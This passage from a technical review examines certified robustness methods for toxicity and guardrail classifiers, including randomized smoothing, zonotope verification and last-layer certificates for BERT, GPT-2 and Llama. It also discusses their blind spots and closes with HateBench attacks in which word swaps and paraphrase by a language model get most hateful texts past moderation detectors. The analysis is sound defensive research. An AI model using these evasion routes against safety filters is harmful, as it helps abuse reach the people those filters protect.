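"You are an idiot" and "you are an angel" differ by one word. RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel all allow any word to replace any other, so a radius-one certificate for the first sentence would prove that the classifier flags the second as toxic too. A classifier that gets both sentences right therefore cannot have a radius-one certificate for either.

This limit comes from the perturbation set, so a better proof method or a larger network cannot remove it. If m edits are enough to make an abusive comment harmless, a correct classifier has a certified radius of at most m − 1 for that comment, and m is usually 1 for a short insult.

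The problem is worse for harmless comments, because almost any of them becomes abusive if the author adds one insult. Under edit distance, a certificate for a harmless comment therefore proves that the classifier would miss an added insult. Certifying harmless verdicts on received comments is a sensible check when only listed swaps are allowed, but it makes no sense when any edit is allowed. Spam and news filters have less trouble because one added word rarely turns an ordinary email into spam.

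The natural solution is to restrict substitutions to a synonym list again. If "idiot" may be replaced with "fool" or "moron" but not "angel", a correct classifier can give every allowed version the same label.

However, adding a list to RanMASK or CERT-ED would help little. Zeng and colleagues already limit how far an attack may change the meaning, but their bound does not use that limit. Δ depends on how many copies show a changed word, which is the same whether "idiot" becomes "fool" or "angel". A comment whose classification depends on one word would still lack a certificate.

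SAFER's copies replace the insult with a related word from its list instead of hiding it. If the related words are mostly insults, most copies remain toxic, and swapping "idiot" for "fool" barely changes the mix of copies. SAFER can therefore in principle certify a one-word insult, which the list-free methods cannot do without also flagging compliments.

The result depends on which words the chains collect. Jia and colleagues found that following synonyms of synonyms put "good" and "terrible" in the same group. SAFER reduces this problem by keeping only the 100 nearest words, but those words may not be equally abusive. If 60 of the 100 words linked to "idiot" were harmless, a comment whose only abuse was that word would have a toxic share of at most about 0.4, and g would miss it even without rewording. Ye and colleagues tested only reviews, so it is unknown how often this would happen with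 insults.

The reply therefore restores a sensible set, but the certificate again covers only the listed words, a limitation Zeng and colleagues dropped the list to avoid. A platform might combine a hand-checked list of insults with a separate step that normalises spelling, but the certificate would have to cover that step too.

### Sampling error

The bounds above use exact vote shares, which a platform could compute for a short comment. A 20-word comment with four words kept has 4,845 possible copies, fewer than the published methods sample, and classifying all of them would remove the statistical error. Masking five words out of 20 gives 15,504 distinct copies. Zeng and colleagues call full enumeration infeasible and give this count as 1,860,480, because they count each set of five words once for every order in which the words could be picked.

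Longer comments need sampling. A 38-word text with four words kept already has 73,815 possible copies. The methods classify a few thousand random copies and calculate a lower limit on the true toxic share, with a small probability α that the limit is wrong. If 3,750 of 5,000 copies are toxic, the observed share is 0.75, and the lower limit at α = 5% is about 0.74. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 0.54, so the comment is still certified. If 75 of only 100 copies are toxic, the lower limit is about 0.67. Subtracting 0.20 then leaves 0.47, which is too low to certify the same comment.

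RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel all use an α of 5%, which is normal in a research paper but very high for a platform. α applies to every comment the platform tests, including those that don't earn a certificate. If it tests a million comments, about 50,000 could receive invalid certificates at 5%, or about 1,000 at 0.1%. These are upper limits, since a certificate can hold even if the estimate behind it was too optimistic. But if only 100,000 of the million comments earn certificates, all 1,000 errors at 0.1% could be among them.

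Choosing a smaller α lowers the limit on the toxic share only slightly. In the example with 5,000 copies, reducing α to one in a billion lowers the limit to about 0.71. That still leaves 0.51 after one change, so the certificate holds.

The platform can also err when it judges the reworded comment, because the certificate concerns the exact vote and the platform only estimates that vote from a new sample. Suppose the true toxic share has fallen to the guaranteed minimum of 0.55. A sample of 1,000 copies gives the wrong majority less than 0.1% of the time, but a sample of 100, which both Zeng's team and the CERT-ED group used to speed up their attack tests, does so about one time in six. An author could then repost the same text until it got through, unless the platform always used the same random copies for the same text.

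### The cost in model calls

An ordinary classifier runs once per comment. RanMASK runs it on 1,000 altered copies to choose a label and on another 5,000 to certify that label. CERT-ED and AdaptDel each use 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it.

On one Nvidia A100 processor, CERT-ED took an average of 2.4 seconds for a news item of about 38 words and 3.3 seconds for a film review. RanMASK took 4.0 and 13.3 seconds because its masked copies are as long as the original text, while CERT-ED shortens its copies by deletion.

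At 2.4 seconds per comment, certifying the 500 million comments that Perspective once handled each day would take almost 14,000 such processors running around the clock. The platform could certify only a sample, but it would still have to classify every comment by vote, since the guarantee applies only to the vote. Even 100 copies per comment would require 100 times as many model calls. RoBERTa is also small by current standards, and moderation systems built on large language models need far more computation per call.

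Smoothing could be affordable in narrower uses, such as appeals or periodic audits, where a few seconds per comment matter less.

### A radius computed on filtered text

CluCERT (2025) applies smoothing to large language models. It filters the text first and computes the certified radius on the filtered version. Removing irrelevant wording reduces the compute needed and may make the votes more decisive. But an evader would reword the original post, not the filtered version.

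Let F be the filter and r the radius certified around F(x). The certificate covers every filtered text within r changes of F(x). For it to reach the posted comment, one also needs a proof that

for every x′ in P(x): F(x′) is within r changes of F(x).

A simple filter can satisfy this condition. If F deletes words on a fixed list, each edit to the comment causes at most one edit in the filtered text. A certified radius of two edits on the filtered text therefore gives a radius of at least two on the original comment. This works for edit distance, but not for a certificate that requires texts of equal length, because replacing a listed word with an unlisted one makes the filtered text longer.

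If a filter selects words by meaning, it is much harder to bound how much its output can change. Suppose it keeps the six words it ranks as most important in a 20-word comment. Replacing one word in the comment could change the ranking enough that three of the six kept words are different. A certified radius of two would not cover those three changes, even though the comment's author made only one. The filter might even drop the reworded insult, leaving no abuse in the text being voted on.

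A radius on the filtered text therefore does not guarantee robustness for the comment the user posted. A platform could get that guarantee by treating the filter and classifier together as f and altering the comment before filtering it. The original argument would then apply unchanged, provided that the filter always gives the same output for the same input. But the platform would have to run the filter on each of the thousands of copies, which would cancel much of the saving.

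## A small transformer verified for toxicity detection

The certification results so far come from film reviews, news and spam. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich applied a proof method to toxicity detection. They trained a small transformer to flag toxic text and tried to prove that swapping one toxic term for another would not change the classification. They published the paper in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026 with a larger test.

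Like interval bounds, the proofs follow every number through the network, but they use zonotopes instead of intervals.

### Earlier proofs for transformers

Attention is the hardest part of a transformer to bound because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the same words. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published what they believe was the first verification method for these networks. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, they bound the product by two linear expressions:

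l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ x·y ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

Suppose x = 2 + β and y = 3 − β, where β is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Then x lies between 1 and 3, y lies between 2 and 4, and one rises whenever the other falls. Interval bounds don't account for that connection, so they put the product between 2 and 12. The linear expressions give the product a lower limit of 5 + β and an upper limit of 7 + 3β, so it must lie between 4 and 10. Its true range is 4 to 6.25.

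Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that a mirror-image upper limit is equally valid. In the example it is 7 − β, which never exceeds 8. Adding a quarter of the first limit to three quarters of the second gives 7, which is better than either limit alone. Their method looks for good combinations of this kind. It was more precise than Shi's method on most of 1,400 verification tasks. The tasks used sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

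Shi's method allowed at most two altered words per text, according to Chen and colleagues. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, removed that limit by using zonotopes. They certified an average radius 28 times larger than the best earlier method could. They were also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by a synonym.

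### How a zonotope works

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and each g is a fixed list of numbers. Each β stands for one source of uncertainty, and several numbers in the network can depend on the same β.

Sharing symbols keeps the intervals from doubling as they did in the earlier two-layer example. A zonotope represents a as 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and b as 0.5 + 0.5β₂, so the first layer gives p = a + b = 1 + 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ and q = a − b = 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂. When the next layer computes (p + q)/2, β₂ cancels and the result is 0.5 + 0.5β₁, which is a with its original range of 0 to 1.

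Linear layers therefore introduce no error. Other steps do, and the method adds a new β to cover each error. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built an early zonotope verifier in 2018 for simpler networks. It handles functions such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input to that function is β₁, a valid enclosure of the output is

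0.25 + 0.5β₁ + 0.25β₂.

The real output lies between 0 and 1, but the enclosure runs from −0.5 to 1.

Products also need an extra term. In the attention example, (2 + β)(3 − β) equals 6 + β − β². Since −β² lies between −1 and 0, the expression 5.5 + β + 0.5β′ encloses the product, where β′ is a new variable between −1 and 1. This gives limits of 4 and 7, which are much closer to the product's true range than the interval limits of 2 and 12.

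These errors still build up over many layers, so the method is sound but incomplete. A zonotope also can't tighten a loose starting shape. The box around "idiot", "fool" and "moron" is itself a zonotope, and its empty corner still has a score of −0.1.

### Training the embeddings first

Chen and colleagues therefore shape the embeddings before they train the classifier. They take toxic terms from a public list of bad words and train an embedding layer on pairs of terms, some similar and some unrelated. For two terms at distance d, the quantity to minimise is

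α·d if they are similar, and max(0, m − d) if they are unrelated.

For toxic terms, α is 20 and m is 0.5. Two insults at a distance of 0.1 therefore contribute a loss of 2, which training reduces by pulling them together. An insult and an unrelated term at the same distance contribute 0.4, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 0.5. Further training on WordNet synonyms teaches the layer some general vocabulary.

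The training spaced many terms as intended. A swear word and a version spelt with a digit ended up 0.0015 apart, while an insult and "fried egg" ended up 0.14 apart. Each distance is the largest difference between the two embeddings in any one coordinate, which is the measure used in the proofs.

The group then freezes the embeddings so that later training can't move the toxic terms apart again. It trains a transformer on top of them with three blocks, each made up of one round of attention followed by a small ordinary network. Each block has two attention heads, and the model represents each word or word fragment by only eight numbers, compared with 768 in the standard BERT.

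### From a ball to a certificate

To verify a sentence, the method lets each of the eight numbers for every word vary by up to ε in either direction. The possible values for each word form a cube, which mathematicians call a ball under this measure of distance. The verifier passes the balls for all the words through the network together and checks whether the classification is the same throughout the resulting zonotope. It repeats this with larger and smaller values of ε to narrow down ε_max, the largest value that passes the check.

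Let δ be the distance from a word in the sentence to its farthest permitted substitute, taking the largest such distance over all the words. The sentence is certified if

δ ≤ ε_max.

For example, two of the toxic terms are 0.0041 apart. If a sentence contains one of them and has a verified radius of 0.005, the other term lies inside the ball, so swapping them provably leaves the verdict unchanged. The proof does not cover the swap if the radius is 0.003.

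This approach has an advantage over Jia's boxes, which start from a fixed list of substitutes. Once the group has found the radius for a sentence, it can check another one-for-one swap by measuring a distance. The disadvantage is that every word gets the same ε, so the verdict must hold under changes to "the" and "you" as large as the changes to the insult, even though the evader may have no reason to change those words.

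### Half of 50 sentences

In the toxicity experiment, Chen and colleagues used one value of δ for every sentence. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of each common toxic term and found that the largest distance between any term and its neighbours was about 0.0045, or roughly 0.25% of the range of values in the embedding.

The revised paper reports 95% test accuracy and certificates for 25 of 50 sentences (50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%). The first version reported 91% accuracy and certificates for 15 of 20 sentences (75%, with an interval of about 53% to 89%).

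The 50% figure also depends heavily on δ, because many of the radii are close to it. The paper lists all 50 radii, so readers can count how many sentences would pass at other values of δ.

| Radius required | Sentences certified |
|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 35 of 50 |
| 0.0042 | 31 of 50 |
| 0.0045 | 25 of 50 |
| 0.0050 | 12 of 50 |

The common threshold of 0.0045 is too strict for some sentences. The paper lists the 50 neighbours of one insult, and the farthest is 0.0042 away, so a radius of 0.0042 would be enough for a sentence whose only toxic term is that insult.

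The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 sentences were toxic, which is a more serious gap for moderation. Its appendix describes a sample of 20 split equally between toxic and harmless sentences. If the 50 were also split equally, the 25 certificates could cover all of the toxic sentences, some of them or none. The 50% certification rate also includes any certified verdicts that were wrong, so certified accuracy could be lower.

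The origin of the sentences is also unclear. The captions describe a held-out test set, but according to the appendix the sentences came from the training data. A network may be more confident about texts it was trained on, which would make its classifications of them easier to certify.

Even the dataset is uncertain. Chen and colleagues say they used a curated version of Jigsaw's toxic comments with three categories: neutral, offensive and hate speech. But the source they cite is a 2017 paper by Davidson and colleagues on hate speech and offensive language. The three categories match those of the tweets in the ToxicTrap experiments, not the Jigsaw labels such as insult, threat and obscenity, so the group probably used the tweets.

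This also makes the 95% accuracy hard to judge, because the share of toxic texts in the test set is unknown.

### The comparison with adversarial training

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes the network easier to certify. For each toxic training sentence, they added three versions in which each word had an 80% chance of being replaced with a WordNet synonym. The share of certified sentences rose from 0% to 44%, and test accuracy stayed at 91%.

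This is a large improvement over a weak baseline. Both networks in the comparison used a different embedding, trained with m = 0.3 instead of 0.5. With this embedding, none of the ordinary network's sentences were certified, whereas 50% of the main model's sentences were certified without adversarial training. The appendix therefore shows that adversarial training can make certification possible for a network with an unfavourable embedding, but not that it would improve the main model.

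The synonyms were poor. In one example from the paper's other task, salary prediction, "native country" became "aborigine country" and "sex is male" became "sex be male". Training on such sentences may make a network less sensitive to odd wording in general, which would make its robustness easier to prove but do little to help it recognize real attempts to evade detection.

### Near in the embedding, different in meaning

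According to the paper's abstract, manipulated toxic inputs are "consistently detected and appropriately censored". The proofs can support that claim only if the words inside a ball are the ones an evader would use.

The printed neighbours of the insult suggest otherwise. Of the 50 entries, 26 are word fragments, such as the ending "ter", and six are punctuation marks. The nearest neighbour, at 0.0016, is the marker that fills the empty space after a short text. The remaining 17 include several swear words, but also "shy", "pack", "pick" and "mother". Chen and colleagues inspected the list and judged most of the neighbours to be related to toxicity. Some of the fragments may be parts of disguised swear words, but a reader would not take "shy" for an insult.

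Many of these neighbours probably result from how the group handles rare words. Its tokenizer, the program that divides text into units for the network, splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces. One compound swear word becomes "mother", a hyphen, a shorter swear word and "er". The group averages the embeddings of the pieces and pulls that average towards other toxic terms, which also moves the embeddings of "mother" and the hyphen.

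The network's only input is the embeddings, and little in them distinguishes "shy" from the insult 0.0027 away. Suppose the network flags a comment containing the insult, with a certified radius of 0.0045. The certificate then proves that it also flags the comment when "shy" replaces the insult. The reverse case is worse for moderation. If the network passes "she is shy" as harmless with the same certified radius, the certificate proves that it also passes the comment when the insult replaces "shy".

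The "idiot" and "angel" problem from randomized smoothing also occurs here, but on a smaller scale because a ball allows only nearby replacements. This embedding leaves some harmless words inside insults' balls. A better-trained embedding could in principle keep harmless words outside every insult's ball, and then even a one-word insult could receive a meaningful certificate.

The choice of toxic terms is also a problem. The group's examples include "gay", which is 0.0033 from a swear word in the trained embedding. A network certified at 0.0045 must therefore classify a sentence the same way with either word, which is wrong whenever "gay" simply describes a person.

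Words with related meanings can also end up far apart. Training for the salary task was supposed to bring male and female terms together in the embedding, but "wizard" and "witch" remained 0.054 apart, about 180 times that experiment's threshold of 0.0003. "Deer" was only 0.0002 from "female". Because the threshold comes from the nearest neighbours, a pair that training failed to bring together doesn't raise it. The test omits synonyms outside the neighbourhood, so a sentence can count as certified without being checked against them.

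### New spellings and paraphrases

Chen and colleagues give the example of a user respelling a mild swear word with two z's, and say that their model can verify such edits. The two forms are 0.0023 apart, well inside the radius of 0.0045. However, that distance may be between averages over several word pieces. If the classifier reads the pieces one at a time, as BERT does, the respelling may occupy more positions than the original. If it does, the ball of that radius would not contain the altered comment, because the ball has a fixed number of positions.

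A new spelling is therefore covered only if it produces the same number of pieces and each piece falls inside the ball at its position. An evader may easily change the number of pieces by inserting a space, adding a friendly word or splitting an insult into fragments.

Full paraphrases are even further from being verified. The paper uses the phrase "different paraphrasing of toxic languages", but its proofs cover only one-for-one swaps of nearby terms. Even for these swaps, the proofs don't reach the chosen threshold for half of the tested sentences.

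### Size and upkeep

The group excluded BERT and other large pre-trained models because verifying them was intractable. It also argues that a small network is enough because explicit toxic words make toxicity easy to detect. More blocks, it says, would probably cause overfitting. The argument that a small network is enough is plausible for comments full of swear words, but less so for the code words that Roblox users invented or for insults that depend on context.

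The salary experiments show how quickly certification can fail in a larger network. In the first version of the paper, a network with eight blocks was certified on all 20 test sentences, while one with ten blocks was certified on only 20% of them. Both had 88% test accuracy. Depth may not be the only cause, because the two networks also used different settings for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both networks were tiny, representing each word with eight numbers, as the toxicity model did. Researchers have since tried to verify larger moderation models by starting from their internal representations instead of the words.

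Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts must curate the word lists and keep updating them. The existing proofs cover a new insult if it already lies inside the relevant balls. Otherwise, the platform has to retrain the embeddings to bring it closer, probably retrain the classifier built on them too, and then certify every sentence again.

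## Guardrail classifiers verified on their internal representations

Chen and colleagues could verify only a tiny network because their bounds had to pass through every layer. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) skipped every layer except the last, which let them apply a proof to classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) and Llama-3.1-8B (a Meta model with eight billion parameters). They trained all three as guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, and tested them on toxic text.

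The earlier methods certify a comment and its permitted rewordings. Because this method skips the layers, it instead takes a region of the values that the network computes just before its output and tries to prove that the classifier flags every point in that region.

### The last step of a classifier

A transformer classifier condenses the whole text into one list of numbers, v, which is its internal representation of the text. The list has 768 numbers in the standard BERT and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, called the bias, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

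z = w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d + b, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The score rises whenever z rises, so the lowest score in a region occurs where z is lowest. If the region is a box in which each number vᵢ lies between ℓᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest value is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢℓᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

For example, take two numbers with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The first number lies between 0.2 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.8. The score is lowest when the number with the positive weight is at its lower limit and the number with the negative weight is at its upper limit, so z_min = 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1. This gives a minimum score of 0.525, so the whole box is certified at a threshold of 0.48 but not at 0.60.

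Jia and colleagues use the same rule for linear layers. Here the box passes through only one layer, so no error builds up and the answer is exact for the box. If the proof fails, some point in the box scores at or below the threshold, but that point may not be the representation of any text.

### Boxes around 10,000 toxic texts

Kezins and colleagues define toxicity by example. They ran 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting representations. The classifiers were trained on a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0. The group used 100 toxic and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts to choose thresholds and measure ordinary performance.

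They rotate the axes to fit the data before drawing a box. Suppose two texts have the representations (0, 0) and (1, 1). A box aligned with the original axes is a full square, which includes the empty corner (0, 1). With weights of 1 and −1, z is lower at that corner than at either text. If one axis runs along the diagonal instead, the box shrinks to the line between the two texts and excludes that corner. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

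The group also tried sorting the texts into clusters and drawing a separate box around each one.

They tested every version at two thresholds. The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between catching toxic texts and not flagging harmless ones. The permissive threshold equals the lowest score among the 100 toxic evaluation texts, so it flags all of them, but it also causes more false alarms for BERT and GPT-2. For Llama the two thresholds are the same.

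The method certified none of the classifiers. For each one, it found a point that the classifier does not flag, whether it used one box or several, and at both thresholds. For the clustered boxes, the paper gives one result per classifier rather than one per box, so some individual boxes may have passed.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" that ordinary testing does not rule out.

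### Why the single box had to fail

The single box contains all 10,000 texts, and each classifier missed at least one of them. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below both thresholds. The proof therefore had to fail, and scoring the texts would have shown this in advance.

Kezins and colleagues report these scores and take them as confirmation that the holes are real, which is fair because the missed texts are real failures. The two missed texts they print are lists of stereotypes, one about women and one about Chinese people, each followed by a rambling reply from a language model. Llama had caught all 100 toxic evaluation texts, so the larger sample revealed something new. But scoring 10,000 texts is ordinary testing, and it found these failures without a proof.

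Because the last step is linear, if two texts have z values of 0.3 and 0.9, the point halfway between them has a z of 0.6. No point between the texts can score lower than the lowest-scoring text, so a classifier that flags all the texts also flags everything between them. A box adds only the corners outside that range, so a failure means either that the classifier missed a known text or that it gave a low score to a corner that may match no text.

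A box drawn only around correctly flagged texts would separate these two cases. The clustered boxes come closer because the clustering method can leave isolated texts outside every box, but the paper does not report whether the boxes that failed contained any texts the classifier missed.

A developer can also do little with a failing point. Kezins and colleagues consider it impossible to turn such a point back into text, because the whole input has been compressed into a single list of numbers. Without the text, nobody can read the evasion, check that it is toxic or add it to the training data.

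### What else falls inside the box

A certificate for a box is desirable only if the box contains toxic texts and few others. Kezins and colleagues checked this by drawing boxes around 9,900 of the toxic texts and counting how many of the remaining 100 toxic texts and the 100 harmless texts fell inside.

GPT-2's single box held 83% of the new toxic texts, with a precision of 56%. The paper defines precision as the share of harmless texts left outside the box, which would put 44 of the 100 harmless texts inside. Under the usual definition, the share of texts inside the box that are toxic, 65 harmless texts would be inside. Either way, a certificate for this box would prove that the classifier flags about half of these harmless texts, so a good classifier should fail certification.

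Llama's box contained few harmless texts but only 23% of the new toxic ones. Kezins and colleagues suggest that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely, but much of the difference is probably due to its longer list of numbers for each text. A new text falls outside the box if any of its numbers is higher or lower than in all 9,900 texts, which has a chance of 2 in 9,901 for any single number. If the numbers varied independently, a text would have about a 44% chance of falling inside the box with Llama's 4,096 numbers, and about an 86% chance with the basic GPT-2's 768, close to the 83% observed for GPT-2.

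Splitting the texts into clusters did not solve the problem. For Llama, the share of new toxic texts inside a box rose to only 28%, while precision fell from 89% to about 64%.

### A probability instead of a worst case

The second method replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the toxic texts as one or more clouds of points that thin out gradually from the middle. Each cloud c has a weight π_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.

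The last step of the classifier turns each cloud into a bell curve of z values, with mean m_c = w · μ_c + b and standard deviation s_c = √(wᵀΣ_c w). A threshold of t on the score is the same as a threshold of ln(t/(1 − t)) on z. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is then

coverage = Σ π_c · Φ((m_c − ln(t/(1 − t))) / s_c),

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a.

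Suppose there is one cloud, whose z values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.48 corresponds to a z of −0.08, so the coverage is Φ(1.08), or 86%. Lowering the threshold to 0.13, a z of −1.90, raises the coverage to 99.8%.

The probability is for a point drawn at random from the fitted clouds. The table compares it with the share of the 100 toxic evaluation texts that each classifier flagged.

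| Classifier and threshold | Evaluation texts flagged | Mixture coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced (0.48) | 86% | 55% |
| BERT, permissive (0.13) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced (0.37) | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-2, permissive (0.15) | 100% | 98% |
| Llama, both (0.80) | 100% | 80% |

BERT's coverage of 100% is rounded, since a bell curve never reaches zero. One of the toxic texts used to fit the cloud scored 0.070, well below the threshold of 0.13. A certificate of this kind can therefore show 100% coverage even though the classifier misses a text already known to be toxic.

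The 55% for BERT is hard to reconcile with the 86%. BERT's mixture has a single cloud, so its coverage depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the 10,000 texts' z values. The 55% is in effect a bell-curve estimate of the share of those texts that BERT flags. A random sample of 100 would rarely be off by 31 percentage points, so either the evaluation texts were unusually easy or the z values do not follow a bell curve. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above 0.48 would give the true share, but the paper does not report that count.

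Llama's 80% looks too low for a similar reason. Its threshold is the lowest score among 100 toxic texts, so if those texts were a random sample, about 99% of the others should score higher. The gap probably arises because Kezins and colleagues treated the numbers within each cloud as uncorrelated. They did this because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 texts. Ignoring correlations can badly distort the estimated spread of z. For example, if two numbers with equal weights always change by equal and opposite amounts, their sum stays constant, but the fit treats it as varying.

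The abstract describes Llama's coverage as robust "across varying boundaries". It could not have varied, because Llama's two thresholds are identical.

### What these results say about rewording

None of the mixture figures measures resistance to rewording. The clouds describe ToxiGen texts as written, whereas an evader searches for wordings that score low. The mixture also doesn't link a comment to its reworded versions, so coverage could be 90% whether every flagged comment has a rewording that escapes detection or none does.

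A certified box would have the same gap. To protect a comment x, one needs two proofs. The first is that the classifier flags every point in the region R, which is what the box formula checks. The second is that

for every x′ in P(x): v(x′) lies in R,

where v(x′) is the representation of the reworded comment. That proof has to pass through all the layers that Kezins and colleagues skipped. They acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing about those layers.

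Without the second proof, a platform learns little about any particular comment from a certified box. To find out whether a comment falls inside the box, the platform has to run the network on it, and that run already produces the comment's score.

### Regions built from reworded sentences

The rotated boxes come from earlier work that did try to connect regions with rewording. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) presented a software tool that rewords a sentence many times, converts the versions into embeddings and draws one box around them. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) then measured how well such boxes work.

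They studied a filter that has to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can disclose what it is, and another that has to recognise medical questions. Neither task involves toxicity, but both need the same one-sided guarantee as moderation, because the main danger is the filter missing a relevant text. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that uses this method on the same two tasks.

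The filter uses a pre-trained model to turn each sentence into 384 numbers, reduces these to 30, and classifies the result with a small two-layer network. Only this network is verified. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle tens of millions of weights, while the basic BERT model has about 110 million.

Verification usually covers a ball around one example, as Chen and colleagues did for each word. This works badly for whole sentences because, as Casadio and colleagues explain, very few points near a sentence's embedding correspond to any sentence, whereas every point near a photograph is another photograph. A small ball may contain no sentence except the one at its centre, in which case verifying the ball shows no more than testing that sentence.

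The 2025 study measured both sides of this trade-off. The table shows the share of algorithmically generated rewordings that fell inside at least one region, and the share of regions that the tool ERAN could verify for a network with ordinary training. Each pair lists the result for the robot questions first, then the medical questions.

| Region | Rewordings inside | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|
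| Ball of ±0.005 around each sentence | 2.0% / 0.1% | 88.7% / 97.9% |
| Ball of ±0.05 around each sentence | 38.5% / 28.5% | 0.0% / 5.0% |
| Box around each sentence and its rewordings | 47.7% / 28.7% | 1.8% / 50.1% |
| One box around the whole class | 50.9% / 37.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The smallest balls are easy to verify but almost useless, since they held only 10 of 11,209 medical rewordings. ERAN could not verify the single box around a whole class, even after the group shrank it to exclude known examples of the other class. Kezins and colleagues' box around 10,000 toxic texts is also a whole-class box. They borrowed the group's rotation but did not fit a separate box to each sentence's rewordings.

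For the robot questions, the boxes built from rewordings have almost the same average volume as the larger balls, about 10⁻³⁰. The boxes still contain more rewordings and are easier to verify, so their shape must fit the rewordings better.

The verifier and the training method both made a large difference. Marabou, a slower verifier that settles cases ERAN leaves open, proved 11.7% of the robot boxes and 61.6% of the medical ones. Casadio's group then trained the network on the worst points a search could find inside the boxes, which raised these shares to 45.1% and 82.2%. Adding reworded medical questions to the training data lowered the medical share from 61.6% to 38.2%. For medical questions, a third verifier reached 88.4%, and a fourth rose from 29% to 56% when it used zonotopes instead of boxes.

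### Whether the boxes hold new rewordings

The 47.7% and 28.7% in the table cover all boxes, including unverified ones. If the verified boxes were typical, they would contain about 22% of the robot rewordings and 24% of the medical ones after the special training. The true shares are probably lower, because small boxes are easier to verify and contain fewer rewordings.

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified boxes and used a chatbot, Vicuna, to produce some of the rewordings. With the best network, the boxes contained 21.7% of the robot rewordings and 70.6% of the medical ones. The rewordings tested were probably the same sentences used to build the boxes, because there were exactly as many of them (44,013 and 15,530). A box always contains the sentences that define it, which would explain why the two percentages are so close to the shares of boxes verified,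 21.9% and 73.5%. If the sentences are the same, the results are weak evidence about new rewordings, although Casadio and colleagues present them as evidence that the boxes generalise well.

Larger embedding models made verification harder. Marabou verified 73.5% of the medical boxes with an embedding model of 22 million parameters, but only 20.2% and 24.9% with models of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, respectively. Current moderation models are larger than all three.

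Even a perfect result would cover only variants of sentences already in the collection. A platform would need a box for each known abusive comment, and an evader could use any rewording that falls outside it. Jia and colleagues' boxes contain every allowed word substitution, but their bounds have to be computed through the whole network.

### Whether the boxes exclude other meanings

A verified box can also contain sentences that do not belong there, which Casadio and colleagues call an embedding error. They recommend that every verification study report it. To measure it, they reworded sentences from the opposite class and checked whether any fell inside verified boxes. None did for medical questions. For robot questions, in the worst case, three boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 rewordings, counting overlaps. They divide the three by all 3,400 boxes to get an error rate of 0.09%, but only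 about 744 boxes had been verified, so the rate among verified boxes is 0.4%.

That error is small, and some of the wrongly included sentences were odd, such as "You a liar". But most of the opposite class were questions about unrelated subjects. Moderation has harder cases, such as telling "you are an idiot" from "you are an angel", and nobody has measured how often a box around an insult contains a harmless comment that differs by one word.

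The rewordings are another source of error. Among other changes, Casadio's group added "not" to robot questions, which is harmless because "Are you not a chatbot?" is still a request for disclosure. They didn't use negation for medical questions, since "no pain" differs from "pain". A toxicity version would also have to leave out negation.

Rewordings by a chatbot are harder to control. Two annotators compared 290 rewordings with their originals. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's versions of robot questions no longer belonged to the class, and the other judged that 24% didn't, but they often disagreed about which ones. The group filtered out rewordings whose embeddings were too far from the original, which removed a third of Vicuna's robot questions, but found this measure much more lenient than the annotators.

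In one case, the user originally said they liked to chat to a human and asked, "are you one?" Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in one verified box, the certificate guarantees that the filter gives them the same label.

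## Rewriting by language models and by people

The chatbot rewordings in Casadio's study changed whole sentences, but the originals were ordinary questions, and nobody was trying to get past the filter. Abusive users do try to get past it, and they can use a language model to rewrite an entire comment. No synonym list covers rewrites of that kind.

### Attacks on machine-written hate speech

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted six language models to write about 34 identity groups and labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand. They then used 120 hateful texts to attack three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open-source classifier.

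Some of the attack programs altered characters, some swapped words, and another had BLOOMZ-3B, a small language model, paraphrase the whole text. The best word-swap program got 97.2% of the texts past the detectors on average. Paraphrasing succeeded for 82% to 94% of texts, depending on the detector.

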